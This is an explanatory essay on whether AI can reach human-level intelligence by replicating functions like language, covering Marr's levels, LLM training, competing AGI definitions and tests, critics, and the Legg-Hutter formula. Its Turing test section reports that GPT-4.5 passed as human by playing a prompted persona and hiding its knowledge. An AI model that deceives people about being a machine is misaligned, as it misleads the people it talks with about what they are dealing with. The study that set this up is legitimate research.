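# Can AI Reach Human-Level Intelligence by Replicating Only Some Functions, Such as Language?

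## The claim and the assumptions it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require thought in people, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how much of the human mind a machine would have to reproduce to match people's general abilities, rather than beat them at one task. One widely held view is that a machine needs only certain functions of the mind, above all language, and that engineers can build these without copying the brain.

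Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on which tasks and how well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the current argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. It first learns to predict the next piece of text, then usually goes through other kinds of training.

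### Three assumptions

Stated in full, the claim is that a machine can match or exceed human intelligence by reproducing certain functions of the mind, without copying the brain. It follows from three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is some capacity, X.
2. Reproducing certain functions, such as language, is enough to give a system X.
3. Engineers can reproduce those functions without copying the mechanism by which the brain carries them out.

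Anyone who accepts all three has to accept the claim, so a critic needs to say which one fails. The choice of X also affects the other two. If X is skill at desk work, language and reasoning may cover most of it. If X includes repairing a roof or calming a frightened child, the list of functions also has to cover perception, movement and social judgement, and engineers have to find a non-biological way to build each of them.

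The alternative to replicating selected functions is whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular brain from a scan of its neurons and connections. An essay in The New Atlantis traces both approaches to the premise that the mind is a computer, and adds that some projects assume this only of part of the mind, such as language comprehension. Emulation does need a premise of that sort, but the claim examined here can rest on a weaker one, since a pocket calculator adds correctly whether or not the human mind is a computer.

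### Readings that make the claim trivial

If human-level intelligence means producing fluent text, then language is all it requires, and LLMs already have it. Even Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, which dwells on the weaknesses of earlier models, grants that language is the one piece of AGI those models had plainly solved. On this definition the claim is true, but it doesn't answer the question people were asking, since hardly anyone who asks whether machines can equal human intelligence means whether they can write grammatical paragraphs.

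Now suppose X is something that only brains have, such as "understanding" defined as an activity of living neurons. A machine without living neurons then cannot have X, even if it cures diseases or proves theorems. The claim is false by definition, and no experiment could support it.

The main dispute is over the definitions in between, under which a machine's performance is evidence but people disagree about how much it proves. The science writer George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. People disagree partly because "human-level" combines two scales, the range of a system's abilities and how good it is at each. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's suggestion in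 September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close could therefore be right on one scale and premature on the other.

### Marr's levels of description

The assumption that engineers can keep a function and change the mechanism requires an account of what a function is. The standard account comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982). Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

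Marr's top level of description, the computational level, covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition mathematically, so the task determines what the register has to compute.

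The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents numbers. A register may use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. It could instead use binary digits or, in principle, Roman numerals, though Marr noted that Roman numerals make arithmetic awkward. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register, but with nerve cells instead of transistors. Two programmers once used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

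In these terms, reproducing a function without copying the brain means keeping the top level fixed and changing one or both of the levels beneath it. Marr's view gives this some support, since he thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each. But he cautioned that some algorithms suit some hardware better than others. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas the computers of his day had comparable numbers of connections and logic gates, which pushed engineers towards doing things one step at a time. A function that is possible on two kinds of hardware may therefore run quickly on one and be impractically slow on the other.

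Another reason the cash register is an easy case is that four conditions about shopping determine that it must add. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions that determines what a mind must compute to be intelligent, which is why the assumption that intelligence is "some capacity X" causes much more trouble than it first seems to.

### How a large language model works

For an LLM, the top level is unusually easy to identify, at least in part. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that engineers write the training objective themselves, so it is one of the few things about such a system that they understand well. The algorithm the network ends up using is much harder to find out, because it is produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

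Training starts with a very large body of text. For the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, the developer Anthropic lists public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that set the strength of its connections) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, it looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible over the whole text:

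$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the sum grows whenever the network gave a low probability to what actually followed.

This stage, called pretraining, yields a system that continues text. It does not yet yield one that answers questions reliably. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes a typical sequence of three stages that ends in reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole outputs and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective as

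$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

that is, the average reward r over outputs o that the model π_θ produces in reply to questions q from a set D. The reward can come from a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and programming it can come from a simple rule that compares the output with a known correct answer.

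Pretraining rewards a model for resembling human text, while reinforcement learning against correct answers rewards it for being right, whatever the wording. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tests the effect of this change on a toy problem, deciding whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. When long worked demonstrations were scarce in the training data, small networks trained only to predict the next token failed on strings they had not seen before. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards made the problem learnable. Solving this puzzle is far from general intelligence, but the result shows that "it only predicts the next word" leaves out a part of training that can determine whether a model solves a problem at all.

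Running the model is simpler. The network takes in the user's text, computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats. Its weights normally stay fixed. Current models often write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Software called a harness gives the model memory, tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic says Mythos 5 produces only text, but text includes program code and commands to other software, so a system that outputs only language can still operate a computer.

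Pretraining can have lasting effects on a model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29. Marr had remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and this looks like an example. GPT-4 performed the same function as a person on the easy inputs, but evidently used a different procedure to do it. Models have improved enormously since then, so the figures are out of date.

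By December 2026 systems built along these lines were doing work that few people can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing the models produced complete designs for three working electronic devices, settled two open questions in black-hole physics, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents estimates of time horizons for the evaluation group METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's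 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally estimated that leading models' time horizons had doubled every four months, and its update, which adds much longer tasks, found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The models did less well at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

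### Which assumption each camp denies

Some critics set a stricter X. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet it would learn and reason better. For Bach, X depends on how efficiently a system learns, so a long list of accomplishments does not establish it. Ben Goertzel, who helped to start the AGI movement, found that OpenAI's Astra model worked faster than he could but did nothing he could not have done himself, and that it lacked a creative spark, though this is one user's impression of one model. Neither man doubts that machines can be intelligent, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but both reject any definition loose enough for present systems to meet.

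Others think reproducing language is not enough because language is too narrow. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher told Scientific American that we should not expect LLMs to think, because "they're language processors". She compared the brain to a Swiss Army knife and an LLM to a very good corkscrew. Her view draws on the finding that language is one of several human faculties, and that someone who loses it can still do mathematics or play chess. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, objected on engineering grounds that a network that has to generate every word or pixel must process details that an intelligent system should discard, such as the ripples on a puddle in a video of a passing car. He wanted developers to abandon generative models for networks that extract only the essentials.

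Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes the opposite view, as Musser reports. He argues that predicting the next word is nominally a narrow task, but doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so a machine that masters language also acquires a broader capacity. He accepts that human brains keep language apart from reasoning but holds that LLMs have no such clean separation. Kanwisher's corkscrew comparison assumes that the machine is divided up as the brain is. If it is not, the anatomy of the brain cannot settle what a language model can do, and researchers have to test the model. The results from late 2026 are hard to reconcile with the comparison, but those systems also had reinforcement learning and tools, so the results do not show that language alone was enough.

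A third group holds that engineers cannot reproduce the relevant functions without the brain's own biological machinery. Bernard Baars, the psychologist who devised global workspace theory, sometimes comes close to this position. In his theory, consciousness is a shared forum through which the brain's specialised parts exchange information. Baars regards it as a biological function specific to living beings, and he told Scientific American that conscious computing is "a hypothesis without a shred of evidence". This remark counts against machine intelligence only if intelligence requires consciousness.

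Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a difficulty for all of these camps. On her view, people could agree completely on what X is and still misjudge whether a machine has it. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she mentions a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

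### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence here means the capacity to solve problems, learn and reach goals. Consciousness means having experience, so that it feels like something to be the system. People often confuse the two, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many who say "AGI" are really asking whether the machine has a soul. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates them by listing five levels at which a system can be described when assessing it for consciousness. The first is behaviour and the second is the information processing behind it. The other three divide what Marr had called implementation into the system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling to its surroundings. A machine that matched people on every test would match them at the level of behaviour, which would not count against theories that place consciousness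 at one of the deeper levels.

Global workspace theory connects the two questions because it includes the conjecture that high-level intelligence depends on consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene gave people problems that took several steps to solve and found that they had to think them through consciously. This is evidence about how humans solve such problems. An argument against machine intelligence would also have to show that nothing can solve them without consciousness. A machine that did solve them would then be either conscious or a counterexample to that claim.

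## Intelligence defined by what a system can do

A common way to define machine intelligence is to name something that intelligent people do and ask whether a machine can do it too. Under such definitions, it doesn't matter how the machine does it or whether it feels anything. They suit the claim that a machine needs only certain functions of the mind, because they consider only functions. Different definitions still lead to conflicting verdicts because they involve different tasks and pass marks.

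### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing argued that nobody would then have grounds for calling the person intelligent but not the machine. He meant the test to be broad, so the interrogator may ask about almost anything people can discuss in writing.

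Programs failed versions of the Turing test for decades. In a public online trial reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while human players passed in 66%. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran the full three-player game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each interrogator chatted with another participant and an AI on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was human. The AI was GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, the older GPT-4o, or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

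Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. Llama's rate was 56%, ELIZA's 23% and GPT-4o's 21%. The 73% depended on a prompt that told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and does not know much about the world. When the researchers only told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background information, its rate fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the result, because they consider how easily a model can take on a role to be part of its ability.

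The conversations give more reason to doubt that passing the test shows intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a player was human, so by 2025 a machine had to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how humanlike a machine seems. The difference between seeming human and being intelligent mattered less in Turing's day, when a lack of intelligence was probably the main thing that would give a machine away.

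### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, this definition requires a system to do a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it with little supervision. It does not require the system to be conscious or to think like a human.

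The charter ties intelligence to results that somebody will pay for, which makes its definition harder to meet through clever imitation. But "most" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of what employers spend on wages, and whether a system qualifies would depend on which is meant. Read literally, the definition also includes physical work such as nursing and bricklaying, so a system confined to a computer could outperform every lawyer and programmer and still not meet it.

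For several years this vague sentence had large financial consequences, because some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and revenue were due to change once OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI (Scientific American, *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*). In April 2026 they replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates. OpenAI's revenue payments now run to 2030 and Microsoft's licence to its models to 2032 (Huxiu, *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When one asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission (Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*, 2026).

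### Levels in place of a threshold

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on a grid, Levels of AGI, instead of asking whether they had passed a single threshold. They began with nine earlier definitions and case studies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the principles they drew from these. Evaluators should judge what a system can do, not how it does it, and should not require consciousness. They should also count abilities that nobody has put to use, since legal or safety concerns may keep a capable system off the market. They should test systems on tasks that people value outside the laboratory.

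The grid classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman at level 5. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an expert one the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th, while a superhuman system beats everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. The version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces classes the Go program AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and lists no general virtuoso.

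The grid separates performance from generality, which "human-level" combines, but it measures generality only coarsely. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it. The grid's level 2, "competent", is also harder to reach than its name suggests, because the comparison is with skilled adults. A general system has to do something like match the median translator, accountant, composer and chemist, and a person who could do that would be extraordinary.

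Morris and colleagues left open which tasks belong in the test. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts to answer this question by proposing a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

### A score based on human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already taken a similar approach, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis. This statistical method looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to an underlying ability, such as working memory.

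The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points:

$$\text{AGI score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i, \qquad 0 \le s_i \le 10$$

A score of 100 counts as AGI. Many of the test items are easy for people. In one, the system must put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order. In another, it must judge whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The results for two OpenAI models were as follows.

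| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The memory storage scores are zero because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. GPT-5 could use anything in the current conversation, but it could not reliably remember what a user had taught it a week earlier. Developers work around this by giving the model very long documents or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness and fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated experience.

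Whether a workaround should count depends partly on what is being tested. Using a notebook is cheating if the test is of the bare network, but if the test is of the whole system, including its harness, the notebook is a memory, much as it is for a forgetful person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. The paper credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a favoured model does badly.

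Adding up the ten scores has drawn more criticism than the list of abilities. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) questions whether a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however high its other scores are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, and GPT-5 would score 0 instead of 57. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system could reach 90 and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

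Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the models of 2026 have no official score. Some of their progress would not raise their scores anyway, because the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult who has mastered everything on the list. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that category.

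### The argument that AGI already exists

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They answer that it does, starting from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. This requires breadth (ability in many fields) and depth (strong performance within them). They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

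Chen and colleagues use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. People already reason this way about other people, judging them by their conversation and problem-solving. "We do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding", Chen and colleagues write, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and they want the same standard for machines.

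They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California:

- The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

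Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that leading LLMs had reached the expert tier. Few people reach that tier, and we call the rest intelligent on weaker evidence. The main rival explanation is that LLMs only recombine patterns from their training text. If so, they should fail on truly new problems. By November, when Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, that explanation had become very hard to defend for mathematics.

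Much of the comment argues that general intelligence does not require certain features. It does not require perfection, since no human expert knows everything in their field. Confident errors do not disqualify a machine either, because people have false memories. The comment also argues that a system does not need a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, or a humanlike mental architecture. Its example of intelligence without goals is the Oracle of Delphi, which would have been intelligent if it had really answered every question correctly, even though it spoke only when consulted.

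Philosophers responding at Daily Nous objected to parts of this argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but treats it as human-centred bias when critics ask for human abilities that involve a body. Will Conner replied to the oracle example that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when circumstances change. He also noted that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals all his life. The examples show that a system can be intelligent in some sense without acting in the world, but not that it would be *generally* intelligent.

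Tim Maudlin objects to the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He repeats the old point that a vast lookup table could give the right answers with no intelligence at all, and adds that a good inference has to use everything we know about the case. A quick glance is enough to tell that something in a grocer's shop is fruit, but not if we know that manufacturers have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, we know that a person produces answers with a human brain, and that engineers built an LLM to produce text like ours. Maudlin is right that this background is relevant, and it makes the same behaviour weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. How much weaker depends on whether intelligence requires a process like ours, which Chen and colleagues deny.

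### Two replies

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) rejects the argument because of three objections to its definition of intelligence. First, if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence, then defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular. Second, the definition is too broad, because a good simulation would satisfy it, just as pyrite satisfies "a yellowish metal" as a definition of gold. Third, it lists effects of intelligence, such as mathematics and science, instead of its essence, which Feser takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

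The informal wording is circular, but a definition can avoid this by naming the tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The objection about simulation is more serious. Feser argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so their output can at best imitate thought. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks we know aren't real magic, however astonishing, because we know they rely on sleight of hand. On this view, we don't need an inference to the best explanation of what a computer does, because we know before looking at the evidence that its method rules out real thought.

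This comparison relies on the conclusion it is meant to prove. We can say that sleight of hand is not magic because both ideas are clear enough to compare. To say that computation is not thought, we would need to know what gives human thoughts their meaning. Nerve cells also respond to physical signals, and a reader of Feser's blog asked how people learn meanings when they receive only sounds and behaviour from others. Feser defends his answer at length in his book *Immortal Souls*. If he is right, his conclusion concerns what we should call the machine's activity. It does not identify any tasks that a machine will be unable to perform, so it is consistent with a forecast that AI will do most human work.

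P. D. Magnus, also a philosopher, objects to the question. In *Turing cycles* he notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and that calls to mind robots from films. He worries more that general intelligence may not be a single thing. The history of intelligence testing shows how easily people come to treat a test score as a real thing in the head. Magnus regards human-level intelligence as a "tangle" of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Nature may be yes in one sense and no in another.

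Treating intelligence as one thing is somewhat justified for people, because someone who does well on one kind of mental test tends to do well on others. GPT-5's scores show how far a machine can depart from this pattern. In 2025, a leading model ordinarily had full marks in mathematics and no ability to form new memories, a combination that in a person would indicate a neurological disorder. Using the word "intelligence" for both people and machines encourages readers to assume that abilities come together when they may not.

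### What the tests measure

All of these definitions depend on tests, and Melanie Mitchell thinks most tests of AI are poor. She explains why in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay version of a 2025 lecture. The training data may contain the test questions, or questions close enough for the model to piece together an answer. The model may also exploit an accidental pattern in the test. Developers usually report only how many answers were right, without checking whether the model gives the same answer when they repeat or reword the question.

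She also doubts that tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the general ability it is meant to. An examination for doctors may have construct validity for human candidates, who cannot memorise millions of pages, but lack it for a model that can. The same doubt applies to the Hendrycks score, which is based on adapted human test batteries.

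Mitchell wants AI researchers to look as hard as psychologists do for other explanations when a system succeeds. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, convinced many experts because he could answer even with his trainer away. But he failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst used questioners who did not know the answer or whose faces the horse could not see. More recently, a 2007 experiment appeared to show that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scene, the babies preferred the puppet that pushed. After further argument, a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

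Mitchell's own experiments on AI follow this approach. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on puzzles such as working out what *pqrs* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in a different order or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. In another study, her group gave models and people simple visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. When their answers were right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time, and the models, which included OpenAI's o3, did so about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models gave a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident.

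These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so we cannot infer from the figures how current ones would do. Some of Mitchell's worries are also weak objections to the best recent results. Nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into the training data before one existed, and a proof that relies on an accidental pattern is wrong. But construct validity remains a problem, because success in mathematics may be weak evidence of other abilities. The models that METR tested, for example, did well at long software tasks but poorly at designing evaluations.

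### One model under five definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of the model that "AGI has arrived", and Brockman said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. The table below applies the five definitions to Astra. The benchmark results come from 吴, and the verdicts are unofficial judgements based on published evidence.

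| Definition | Pass mark | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human | GPT-4.5, a much weaker model, passed in 2025 | Very probably passes |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench (office workflows) and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | Not shown |
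| Levels of AGI | None; the result is a level | Far above an unskilled person at many tasks; no comparison with skilled adults across a wide range | Level 1 at least, perhaps level 2 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 points out of 100 | No official score; weak at carrying what it learns from one task to the next | Almost certainly not |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Yes |

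The charter row is the least certain. Astra's score of 59.3% does not by itself show that it falls short, because people might do better or worse on the same tasks. The condition of high autonomy is a clearer obstacle. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. Few employers would leave a worker unsupervised at those success rates. The same article describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco and lost $62,000 in its first four months, after falling behind on the rent and approving staff leave indiscriminately. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, also finds no proof that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work, and calls it "proto-AGI".

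The memory row concerns a notation that Astra invented during some tests to keep track of an unfamiliar environment. Inventing it looks like a sign of general intelligence, but according to Huxiu, Astra discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks. Giving the model a lasting memory could add up to ten points to its Hendrycks score, but would probably make no difference in a five-minute Turing test. Greater reliability on day-long office jobs would most improve its standing under the charter. Chen and colleagues would need neither improvement, since they had already reached their verdict on the previous winter's models.

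## Intelligence defined by how well a system learns

A student who has memorised every past exam paper can get the same mark as one who understands the subject. By definitions based on performance, the two students are equally intelligent, at least until the questions change. Some researchers therefore define intelligence by how well a system copes with problems that nobody prepared it for. By this definition, learning must be one of the functions a machine replicates.

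### Universal intelligence

The most general definition of this kind comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They collected about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a formula.

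An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a maze or a chess opponent. After each action the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, and μ is any one of them. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment's weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so it halves with every extra bit. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight as a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses.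 The weights also keep the sum over infinitely many environments finite.

Suppose there were only two environments, each with two buttons. In the constant one, the left button always gives a reward. In the alternating one, the rewarded button switches from left to right and back. Suppose their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A rigid agent that always presses left earns 1 in the constant environment and 0.5 in the alternating one. A learner that experiments before it settles on a pattern earns 0.9 and 0.8.

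$$\Upsilon(\text{rigid}) = \tfrac{1}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.5) \approx 0.141$$

$$\Upsilon(\text{learner}) = \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{32}(0.8) \approx 0.138$$

The rigid agent scores slightly higher because always pressing left happens to suit the environment with more weight. The full sum also includes environments where only the right button gives a reward, or where the agent has to find its way through a maze. Pressing left is useless in those, so an agent that can learn would score higher overall.

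Nobody can calculate the full sum, because that requires finding the shortest program that simulates each environment. Finding it means knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built an approximate test that ran simple agents in environments generated from random short programs. The test could compare learning algorithms, but it is hard to imagine giving it to a person.

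A more serious objection is that K(μ) depends on the choice of programming language (the "reference machine"). In a language with a built-in instruction for alternation, the alternating environment might take 3 bits and the constant one 5. The rigid agent's score would then fall to about 0.094 and the learner's to 0.128. This would reverse their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

The choice of language can greatly change the weights, though mathematicians usually consider it harmless because a translator program of fixed length can convert one language into another. Program lengths therefore differ by at most a constant, but each extra bit halves the weight, so a translator of 100 bits allows a factor of 2 to the power of 100. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter tested this on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get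 the highest possible score. They constructed a reference machine that gives most of the weight to worlds where any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine, however foolish, as long as it earns a little reward. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some reference machine, and they called this measure of intelligence "entirely subjective".

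A defender can reply that these machines are contrived and that ordinary programming languages would probably give the same answer in clear cases. This seems right, but the formula does not specify which languages are ordinary. Somebody has to decide which environments matter most, as the designers of every performance test do.

The formula also does not account for where an agent's ability came from. If programmers gave an agent good strategies for the most common environments, it would score at least as well as one that had to discover them.

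### Skill divided by preparation

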